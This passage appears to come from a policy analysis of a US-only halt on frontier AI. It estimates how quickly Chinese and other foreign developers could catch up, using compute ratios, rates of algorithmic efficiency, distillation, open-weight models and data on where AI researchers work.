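A common way to compare countries is to count their large models. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* includes any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Grok 4 used an estimated 5,000 times that much compute, so a country can rank high by producing many models that are far below the frontier. The count also credits a model to every country where its authors' institutions are based, and it may miss models that developers keep secret.

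Counting only strong models gives a very different picture. These are the 50 highest-scoring models in Epoch AI's table from the end of 2025:

| Country in the table | Models in the top 50 |
|---|---|
| United States only | 27 |
| China | 12 |
| United Kingdom and United States (all Google DeepMind) | 11 |
| Any other country | 0 |

Mistral Medium 3 ranked 51st. Britain has 11 of the top 50 models if DeepMind counts as British and none otherwise. The table counts updates separately, including three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so developers that release updates frequently rank higher.

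In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up training compute from Epoch AI's data, which gives more weight to the largest runs. He splits the compute of international models equally between their countries. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total. But the total leaves out models without a compute estimate, and Epoch AI's capability table has no estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 or Mistral Medium 3.

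### Could frontier companies find a refuge abroad?

A US-only halt would also apply to OpenAI's work abroad, so OpenAI could not avoid it by opening a laboratory in Paris. It could try to become a foreign company, but it would have to move its weights and code out of American jurisdiction before the government stopped it. It would be easier for employees to resign and join or start a foreign developer.

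Mistral's early history suggests how quickly a new company could develop a competitive model. Former Google and Meta researchers founded it in April 2023. Ten months later it released Mistral Large, which came 11 months after GPT-4 and took about half as much training compute, an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A company founded during a halt would start with better public methods and stronger open models than Mistral had. But to train a model with half of Grok 4's compute, it would need 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 20 times what Mistral Large took, and American developers have advanced further since Grok 4.

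Finding enough compute for frontier development in Europe would be difficult at first. Europe 2031 puts the continent's share of the world's AI compute at roughly 5%. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, that would be about a million, which is 30 times what a single frontier-scale run needs but less than OpenAI alone used at the time. A refuge from a halt would also need compute for experiments, and much of Europe's compute belongs to American cloud companies that a halt could bind.

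The forecast shows European capacity growing from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031, with 37% of it in France. A country that took in frontier developers could therefore offer them far more capacity late in a long halt than in its first year. But most of the growth depends on American-designed chips, which the US government could withhold from any country that hosted them.

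European governments and businesses might want a European alternative to American models. American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models in 2026, and GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* suggests that American security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is already selling Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models. A halt that froze American models would give these customers another reason to pay for a European alternative.

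If France, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea all joined, an allied halt would close most of the likely refuges for frontier developers, leaving India, Israel and the Gulf states. India and the Gulf states have large sites planned, but their developers start further behind than Mistral, and American companies are due to operate the biggest Gulf campus.

During the first year or two of a US-only halt, China would be much more likely than any of these countries to reach a new capability first. Its best models are several months ahead of Mistral's, and its developers have perhaps 300 times the compute of the cluster that trained Mistral Large 4. Developers in third countries would matter most if China stopped too. Mistral would then probably be the closest to the frontier of the developers still working, and an agreement between the US and China would not bind it unless France joined.

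## How algorithmic efficiency lowers the compute a follower needs

A developer with less compute than the leaders can still reach the old frontier, because better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. If that amount halves every h months, a model that takes C operations to train today will take

C × 2^(−t/h)

in t months' time. With h = 8, a training run of 10^26 FLOP could shrink to about 3.5 × 10^25 in a year without any loss of capability.

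The figure of roughly eight months comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and coauthors, which compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the unrounded result as 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

### How long a follower needs to reach a frozen frontier

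Suppose American developers halt after training a model with compute C, and the best-placed developer elsewhere can afford only C/R. If its budget doubles every d months, it can match the American model when

(C/R) × 2^(t/d) = C × 2^(−t/h).

Solving for t gives

t = log2(R) / (1/h + 1/d).

Here log2(R) is the number of doublings the follower still needs, and 1/h + 1/d is the number it gains each month, 1/h from better methods and 1/d from more chips.

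If R is nine, Parrack's ratio of American to Chinese compute, the follower must double its effective compute 3.17 times to catch up. If better methods halve the compute needed every 8 months (h = 8) and new chips double the follower's compute every 12 months (d = 12), it gains 0.208 doublings a month and catches up in about 15 months. If methods improve half as fast (h = 16), it needs about 22 months. With h = 8 but no new chips, it needs about 25 months, and with new chips but no better methods, it needs about 38 months.

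The formula assumes that both sides start with equally good methods. A follower whose methods are three months behind would need 17 months rather than 15. The formula also leaves out the training run, which might take another three months. And it gives only the time to reach the old frontier, not the delay in reaching capabilities beyond it.

### Recent estimates of the halving time

In February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* listed three sources estimating that the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months. One was *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracked the cost of running open models at a fixed benchmark score. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it estimated that better algorithms cut that cost about threefold a year. Other recent estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

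Controlled experiments give the lowest estimates. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026) trained small models using each year's public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) extrapolated from small experiments to the much larger training runs of 2023 and estimated 2.1-fold a year. Neither study covers reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the recent gains.

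Comparisons of released models give higher figures. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models and found that a given score took 7.5 times less compute in late 2024 than in early 2023, or about 3.5 times less each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used families of Llama models to estimate how much capability improves with compute alone, then attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to better methods. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, but the two older Llama families imply four- or fivefold and the newest implies 20-fold.

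Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year after allowing for the later stages of training, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. Tadepalli gets 2.5-fold a year from a weighted average of four published estimates, giving half the weight to the figure from *The Price of Progress*.

The highest estimate, which is for catching up to existing capabilities, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). The paper tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability, and finds that this amount falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, produce most of this result, because their developers used a lot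 of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, the figure is a poor guide to how fast the best methods improve, though a follower chasing an inefficient model does have an easier target.

This table converts each estimate into a catch-up time, with R = 9 and d = 12 throughout.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Halving time h, in months | Catch-up time, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6× | 18 | 23 |
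| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 11 | 18 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 9 | 16 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 8 | 15 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5× | 7 | 14 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 5 | 11 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 4 | 9 |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 3 to 2 | 8 to 6 |

Catch-up times vary much less than efficiency gains, because the follower's stock of chips grows at the same rate in every row.

### Why the observed lag is shorter

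A model's capability is fixed once a developer releases it, so the formula should also predict how long Chinese developers take to match any single American model. With R = 9, h = 8 and d = 12, the formula gives 15 months, but the recent lag has been about six months. At least one of these inputs must have been wrong for the past few years.

R is the most doubtful value. The ratio of nine compares whole countries. Using Parrack's ratio of 3.5, which compares a leading laboratory in each country, reduces the predicted lag to about nine months. The ratio for individual training runs may differ from both. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically, and that the best models in each country don't always use the most compute.

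Chinese training budgets have probably also doubled faster than once a year. Frontier training compute has doubled about every five and a half months, and Chinese developers must have nearly matched that pace, or the gap would have widened much more. With R = 3.5, h = 8 and d = 5.5, the predicted lag is six months, which matches the observed lag.

Help from the leaders could also explain the short lag. If R really were nine and d were 12, a six-month lag would require the follower's efficiency to improve about 40-fold a year. That is within MIRI's range, and followers might achieve it by copying methods the leaders had already shown to work or by distillation. Distillation looks like a gain in efficiency because counts of training compute usually leave out the compute used for the larger model that produced the training data.

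The observed lag is consistent with both explanations, but they have different implications for a halt. A halt would hardly slow Chinese developers if they keep up because their training budgets are close to American ones. If they keep up because their budgets have been growing quickly, the effect depends on their supply of chips. Moonshot's training runs grew nearly sixfold in eight months, but a developer can sustain such growth for only so long by committing more of its existing chips to one run. With R = 3.5 and a budget that doubles only once a year, catching up takes about nine months. It would take about 12 months if the loss of American research also halved the pace of algorithmic progress. Lifland and colleagues used a different method and also estimated about a year.

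### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula applies the same efficiency gain to everyone, but some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training models of up to 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, with and without particular improvements. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain on their own. They also overlapped, so all of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

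The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew as the researchers used more compute. Extrapolating to the typical training budgets of 2023, they estimated a total gain since 2012 of

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

Switching to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, better balancing model size against the amount of training data contributed 3.7, and changes that help equally at every scale contributed 2.6. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be about 20-fold.

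Chinese developers already use Transformers, so they can't benefit from switching to them again. If they could expect only the kind of efficiency gains that help at every scale, which totaled 2.6-fold in 11 years, h would be about eight years. A follower with R = 9 and d = 12 would then need 34 months to catch up, and would do so almost entirely by adding chips.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic because it leaves out better training data. Patel and Han found that better data contributed a 12-fold gain from 2019 to 2025, compared with 3.7-fold from better model designs. They expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models, but they tested only up to 10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

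The evidence for scale dependence is also thin. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used several orders of magnitude less compute than the runs they extrapolated to. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had already looked for the same effect in data on published models and found it negligible. Still, most efficiency estimates, including Ho and colleagues', assume that gains do not depend on scale, so they could easily overstate how much a follower with little compute would gain.

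If the next big invention is like the Transformer, it will most help the developers with the most compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% with each fourfold increase in compute. At that rate, a developer with nine times the compute gets about twice the gain. A Chinese developer could still use such an invention during an American halt, but would gain less from it than an American company would have.

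*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability eventually stops rising if compute stops growing. But it adds that developers facing a lasting compute shortage might look for methods that make better use of small training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some advances work at any scale, and concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress.

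Compute seems to matter more for surpassing the best existing models than for matching older ones. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier models' performance to their training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in the period they studied. Meanwhile, the least compute a major developer needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. A follower could therefore match the last American models before a halt with fairly little compute, then slow down as it tried to go further.

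### Who produces the gains

A halt would also stop American companies' research. If those companies produce a share s of the efficiency gains a follower would otherwise get, the follower's halving time rises from h to h/(1 − s). With h = 8 months, losing half of the gains raises the halving time to 16 months, which gives the 22-month catch-up time already calculated for R = 9. Losing three quarters raises the halving time to 32 months and the catch-up time to 28 months.

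There is no good estimate of s. The largest advances have mostly come from companies with a lot of compute. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a cycle in which a frontier laboratory makes an advance, and the others work out how it was done and close the gap. But the leading companies also read academic papers and study open models, so it is hard to say how much of a gain to attribute to one country.

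A good deal of useful research needs little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Half would have been possible with only eight H100s. A halt on frontier development would not necessarily stop experiments that small, so American universities could keep discovering and publishing methods that Chinese companies could use.

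The other half of the innovations needed more, and the requirement doubled every year among those that used significant resources. Barnett's catalogue also contains only ideas that worked. Developers need compute for failed ideas too, and for larger tests of promising ones, because many methods that look good in small models fail in big ones. Epoch AI finds that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy ideas from the leaders, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Chinese developers have far more than eight H100s, so a shortage of compute for experiments would slow their research during a halt but not stop it.

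### DeepSeek's methods

The Chinese company DeepSeek has produced important efficiency gains itself. Its multi-head latent attention compresses the key-value cache, which stores information about earlier text that a model uses to write each new word. Its GRPO method reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning by comparing several answers to the same question instead of training a second model to evaluate them. DeepSeek published both, so developers elsewhere can use them.

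After DeepSeek's models drew wide attention in January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the company's innovations were genuine but followed the usual trend. He guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, up from the 1.68-fold his team had estimated in 2020. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result would halve every six months instead of every 16. He estimated that DeepSeek-V3 came about a year after the American models it resembled and was worse than them by the equivalent of about a twofold difference in efficiency, so the trend would predict a training cost about eight times lower (4 × 2).

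Amodei's figures are roughly consistent. DeepSeek reported that its final training run cost about $6 million, and eight times that is $48 million. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls, but a later analysis by Mertens and colleagues also suggests that DeepSeek was not unusually efficient. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft got about 60 times as much as they did. Microsoft's small Phi models rely on synthetic data, so its figure may partly reflect the work of larger models.

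Amodei also noted reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. This suggests that Chinese developers kept up partly because their compute was not far behind. He expected the gap to widen with the next generation of chips.

DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, is harder to explain by ordinary progress. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and speculatively puts OpenAI's o1 at ten times as much. With h = 8, the four months between o1-preview and R1 would have reduced the compute required only 1.4-fold. Amodei argues that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending even $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought large gains, so any company with a strong base model could catch up cheaply. OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked.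 During an American halt, Chinese developers would have to find the next such approach themselves, and would use more of their compute on ideas that failed.

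## Open weights, distillation and published research

On the first day of a US-only halt, developers in other countries would still have all the models they had downloaded, the methods they had learned and the people they had trained. They would stop getting new American models to learn from, and most of the new methods that American companies publish or leak. How much they slowed down would depend on how much of their progress had come from those models and methods.

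### Homegrown and US-derived capability

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people planning a slowdown should ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down, instead of how many months Chinese models are behind, as they usually do. Their December post considers a case in which no deal with China is possible and American companies slow themselves down anyway.

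They divide Chinese models' capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from China's own compute, talent and data, and US-derived ones, which come from the sources in the first column of this table. A halt would affect each of those sources differently.

| US-derived source | What Chinese developers would keep | What a US-only halt would end |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled compute | Chips already in China | Nothing, unless export enforcement also tightened |
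| Distillation | Answers already collected and models trained on them | Answers from new, stronger American models |
| Purchased training environments | Environments already bought | New ones, if the order covered their sellers |
| Espionage and returning researchers | Stolen files and what people know | New discoveries at American companies |
| American models as research tools | Work already done, and existing models if services continued | Better tools |

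The training environments are sets of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, usually scored automatically. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation the most attention because its influence is "plausibly significant" and the United States could do more about it than about most of the others.

A share of capability is not a share of progress, however. If half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability came from American models, Moonshot would lose none of it in a halt. It would lose only the improvements that new American work would have brought. If homegrown inputs produce a share q of a follower's monthly progress, then

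time to reach the old frontier = present lag ÷ q.

If the lag is six months, the follower needs six months when q is 1, a year when q is one half and two years when q is one quarter. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of about a year corresponds to a q between one third and two thirds. The formula is crude, since a company that lost one source of progress would put more effort into the others.

Published American research is on neither list. Anyone who counts everything outside the US-derived list as homegrown will overestimate what China could do alone.

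### The scale of distillation

To distil a model, a developer asks it many questions, records the answers and trains another model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this method legitimate and widely used, because AI companies routinely make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models this way. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

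In February, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it accused of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it attributed another 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Washington think tank SCSP, gives the number of exchanges for each company. The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI has used for MiniMax.

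| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |

DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. By that standard, Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot each collected far more than enough to matter, but DeepSeek did not. All four companies' exchanges together total just over 1% of the 35 trillion tokens Meituan used to train LongCat, so distilled answers can improve the later stages of training but can't replace the main training run.

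These figures are minimums and cover only Claude. They are also one company's accusations against its competitors, and Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls on China. But other American companies have made similar claims. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* notes that Google published evidence of such campaigns at about the same time.

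The US government has taken up the complaint. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that the White House science office published a memo on distillation and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it. In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) described the practice as broadening and warned it could undercut US limits on chip sales.

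China's commerce ministry replied in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Epoch AI has heard a similar rumour about Anthropic and DeepSeek's models. American developers certainly build on Chinese open models, which they can download without deceiving anyone. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers launching products based on these models.

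By September, China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that American companies may be able to stop direct distillation campaigns fairly easily, but that buying other people's recorded conversations with a model is much harder to prevent. Chinese developers could keep buying these records after a halt as long as people still used the old American models.

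### How much distillation is worth

Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Its clearest example is DeepSeek's use of R1 to train several smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems and 62% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 93% on the mathematics but only 49% on GPQA. Distillation reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of a hundred or more in mathematics, but only several-fold on GPQA.

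The savings are also smaller across a broad range of tests. Olmo 3's developers used distillation among other methods, and the model beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Because the other methods contributed, distillation alone saved less than sixfold. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed several-fold, which is a large saving but not enough to make up for having a tenth of a competitor's chips.

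The catch-up formula for algorithmic efficiency can convert such a saving into the delay from losing it. Suppose distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third. Without it, the follower needs log2(3), or about 1.6, more doublings of effective compute, which take about eight months at the earlier example's rate of 0.208 doublings a month. A fivefold saving would take 11 months to replace. The full delay applies only to capabilities that no existing American model has, since followers could still learn the rest from old models or from answers they had saved.

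The time needed could be shorter if Chinese developers found a substitute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a good starting point, and that the big gains come afterwards, when the model practises on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI agrees that distillation can't replace this stage, so a follower needs its own training environments and the compute to use them.

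The Zyphra researcher, whose company also distils other models, thinks Chinese developers do it mainly because it is far cheaper than hiring people to write the same material. China has plenty of experts who could be hired instead. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who calls distillation a shortcut that saves Chinese companies from investing in their own data pipelines. Both accounts could be right if Chinese companies are able to replace the answers from American models but have not yet built the means to do so. A halt would then slow them most in its first year or so.

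A crackdown on distillation could have part of the same effect without a halt. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the crackdown and the chip controls could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That is about three months more than the recent lag, and well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes similar measures will produce.

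### How research spreads

Developers can often rebuild a new method without its inventor's help. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes far better than earlier programs. Within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details, a small academic team built a system that came fairly close, scoring 80 on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Several companies likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

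The groups that imitated AlphaFold and o1 knew that each approach worked, and they succeeded without full descriptions of the original methods. Losing such demonstrations in a halt might therefore hurt followers more than losing American papers.

Even a developer that understands a new method at once needs time to copy it. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months, during which the leaders usually move further ahead. In a halt the leaders would stop advancing, so followers could finish adopting everything that American companies had already revealed. This might remove much of the remaining lag before the loss of new American research had much effect.

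Research would also continue to spread among the developers still at work, and American universities might keep publishing. A US order could cover publication too, but it could not recall papers people already had or stop DeepSeek from publishing.

### What open weights allow

A developer with a model's weights can run it without asking the company that made it, train it further, and use it to write code, generate training data or grade other models' answers. No later law can reliably take the weights back, because anyone may have a copy.

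Running the best open models still requires expensive hardware. At one byte each, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, so just holding them in memory takes ten of Nvidia's B300 chips. Many companies and universities could afford that, but few could afford to serve millions of users.

Further training can improve an existing model a good deal, as Moonshot showed when it turned K3 into K3.1 Pro. Other developers with enough compute and skill could try the same with the published weights, including during a halt.

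A developer that downloaded the K3.1 Pro weights would still need about 32,000 H100-equivalents to train a larger successor at frontier scale, and more for the experiments beforehand. It could use K3.1 Pro to produce training data for the successor, but that would help less than learning from a stronger model.

### Who publishes the strongest weights

Chinese companies publish the best open models. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is the strongest, ahead of models from Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Mistral's Large 4 is weaker than these in general ability. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative, but The Rundown AI reported that K3.1 Pro did better on two coding tests.

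*How far do open weights trail the frontier* measures the gap between open and closed models using their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The same method puts K3.1 Pro four and a half to six months behind. A Mozilla report put Chinese open models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI finds that the open-weight lag has stayed roughly constant even though the gap in training compute has grown. The evidence for the open-weight lag is largely the same as the evidence for the Chinese lag, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open models.

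The lag could grow if those companies stopped publishing their best work. Anthropic thought in May that Chinese laboratories were moving that way, and Alibaba has kept its strongest models closed since 2024. But Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example, and Moonshot published K3 in July. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) credits K3 with compressing a year of policy debate into one news cycle.

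A Chinese company that took the lead during a halt might have less reason to release its models openly. Secrecy would leave Mistral and other followers with less to build on and make it harder for foreign governments to know how far China had got. It would not lengthen the delay as defined here, because the capability would still exist.

### Before and after the old frontier

A halt cannot take back the weights already published, and the most capable open-weight models are only about half a year behind the best American ones. Knowing which methods had worked would help other developers close that gap. If American companies continued to serve customers, those developers could also learn from the strongest models built before the halt and use them in research.

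Most of that help would run out once they reached the old frontier. A follower could therefore catch up at close to its usual speed and then slow down. The simple formula does not allow for this because it holds the homegrown share constant. The newest American models do seem to matter to at least one developer. SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. That shows MiniMax wanted the new model's answers, but not how much they improved its own models.

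When the slowdown began would depend partly on whether the halt also withdrew existing American models from public use. If it did, followers would slow sooner, since they would have to rely on saved answers and their own models. If services kept running, the slowdown would not begin until a foreign model overtook the best American one available.

The current crackdown may give some idea of how large the slowdown would be. If American companies prevent most distillation in 2027 and Chinese models stay about six months behind, those models can't depend much on it. If the lag grows, the cause will be less clear, because the United States is also tightening chip controls.

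## Where AI researchers work and whether they would move

One objection to a US-only halt on frontier AI development is that many researchers would move to countries where the work was still legal and speed up the developers there. To judge this objection, we need to know who these researchers are, what other countries could offer them and how much they would contribute there.

### How analysts count researchers

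Most counts of top researchers start with NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. Analysts record where each author works and where each earned a first degree, and they use the location of the degree as a proxy for country of origin. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, did this for the 2019 and 2022 conferences, most recently in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023).

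Two groups have applied the method to NeurIPS 2025. The Economist sampled 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, traced over 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors. MacroPolo's shares by workplace come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

| Conference | Source | Work in the US | Work in China | First degree from China |
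|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 59% | 11% | 29% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 42% | 28% | 47% |
| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | The Economist | 32% | 37% | 51% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 34% | 41% | 57% |

The field has grown, so the falling American share doesn't mean that researchers have left. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number of US-based authors more than doubled, while the number in China grew about fifteenfold. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that mainland China accounted for about 44% of the total among the top 50 institutions that year at ICLR, another leading conference.

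These counts leave out people who don't publish. The Economist points out that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive frontier laboratories, while Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion. Peking University has replaced Google as the top institution since the 2022 count, but that may only be because Google is publishing less.

A fairly small number of unpublished researchers could change the ranking. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the unrounded Carnegie shares as 40.6% for China and 34.2% for the United States, a gap of about 1,650 people across all the authors at the conference. The two countries would be level if American companies employed about 1,650 more unpublished researchers of this standard than Chinese companies do.

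The Carnegie sample could also be unrepresentative. The study used only authors with full career histories on OpenReview, a website where researchers enter their own details (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

Broader counts depend even more on definitions. The data firm Digital Science finds 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of AI authors and inventors in the United States at 220,520, nearly 16 times Digital Science's US figure. Stanford's data include people who release datasets and models but exclude China, so they can't be combined with Digital Science's figures to compare the two countries.

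### How many came from abroad

About two thirds of the NeurIPS authors who work in the United States took their first degree in another country. In 2019, 31% had taken it in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that the share with Chinese first degrees had reached 38% by 2022. The Economist puts that share at roughly 35% for 2025, the same as the American share, but the Carnegie study finds that it rose by four points after 2022.

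The country where a researcher earned their first degree is an imperfect guide to where they were born, and an even less reliable guide to their citizenship. By this measure, someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Boston counts as American, and a graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing counts as Chinese even if they became an American citizen years ago.

Evidence from inside the frontier companies is patchier. According to a leaked list, half of the first researchers at Meta's superintelligence laboratory were from China. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. Those contributors included marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers may be higher.

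### Who has stayed and who has gone home

IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports the most quoted figure on movement between the two countries, that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States, only one researcher moved the other way. The Carnegie figure behind this compares the number of people with Chinese first degrees working in the United States with the number of people with American first degrees working in China. It leaves out Chinese researchers who go home after an American doctorate. The ratio shows that few Americans work in China, but it doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers return.

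Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked in China and three had gone elsewhere. That is a loss of about 2.3% a year, during a period of visa delays, espionage accusations and pandemic travel bans. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* also found that 87% of leading foreign-born or foreign-educated AI researchers in the United States were still affiliated there in September 2022. Newspaper reports, such as South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026), which covers every field of science, tend to describe individual returns rather than follow a fixed group.

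The ten who returned to China included Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later founded Moonshot AI, the company that now makes the strongest Chinese models.

Younger researchers have changed their behaviour more than established ones. The Economist finds that the share of authors with Chinese first degrees who worked in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. Among those who had also earned a graduate degree abroad, the share rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Damien Ma, who led the Carnegie study, attributes the shift partly to the pull of companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

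The United States is attracting fewer people from other countries too. Stanford HAI reports that the net inflow of AI authors and inventors, measured as a 12-month average, fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, though more people still arrived than left. IANS adds that recent American visa restrictions and research cuts may not yet show up in the conference data, because most authors chose where to study or work years ago.

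### DeepSeek's authors

China can also train frontier researchers without sending them abroad. Johnston and Zegart's April 2025 paper, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, covers the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Only 24% had ties to the United States, and 63% of those had spent one year there. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 researchers across seven papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Among all 356, the share is between 41% and 65%, depending on the 85 whose affiliations they could not find.

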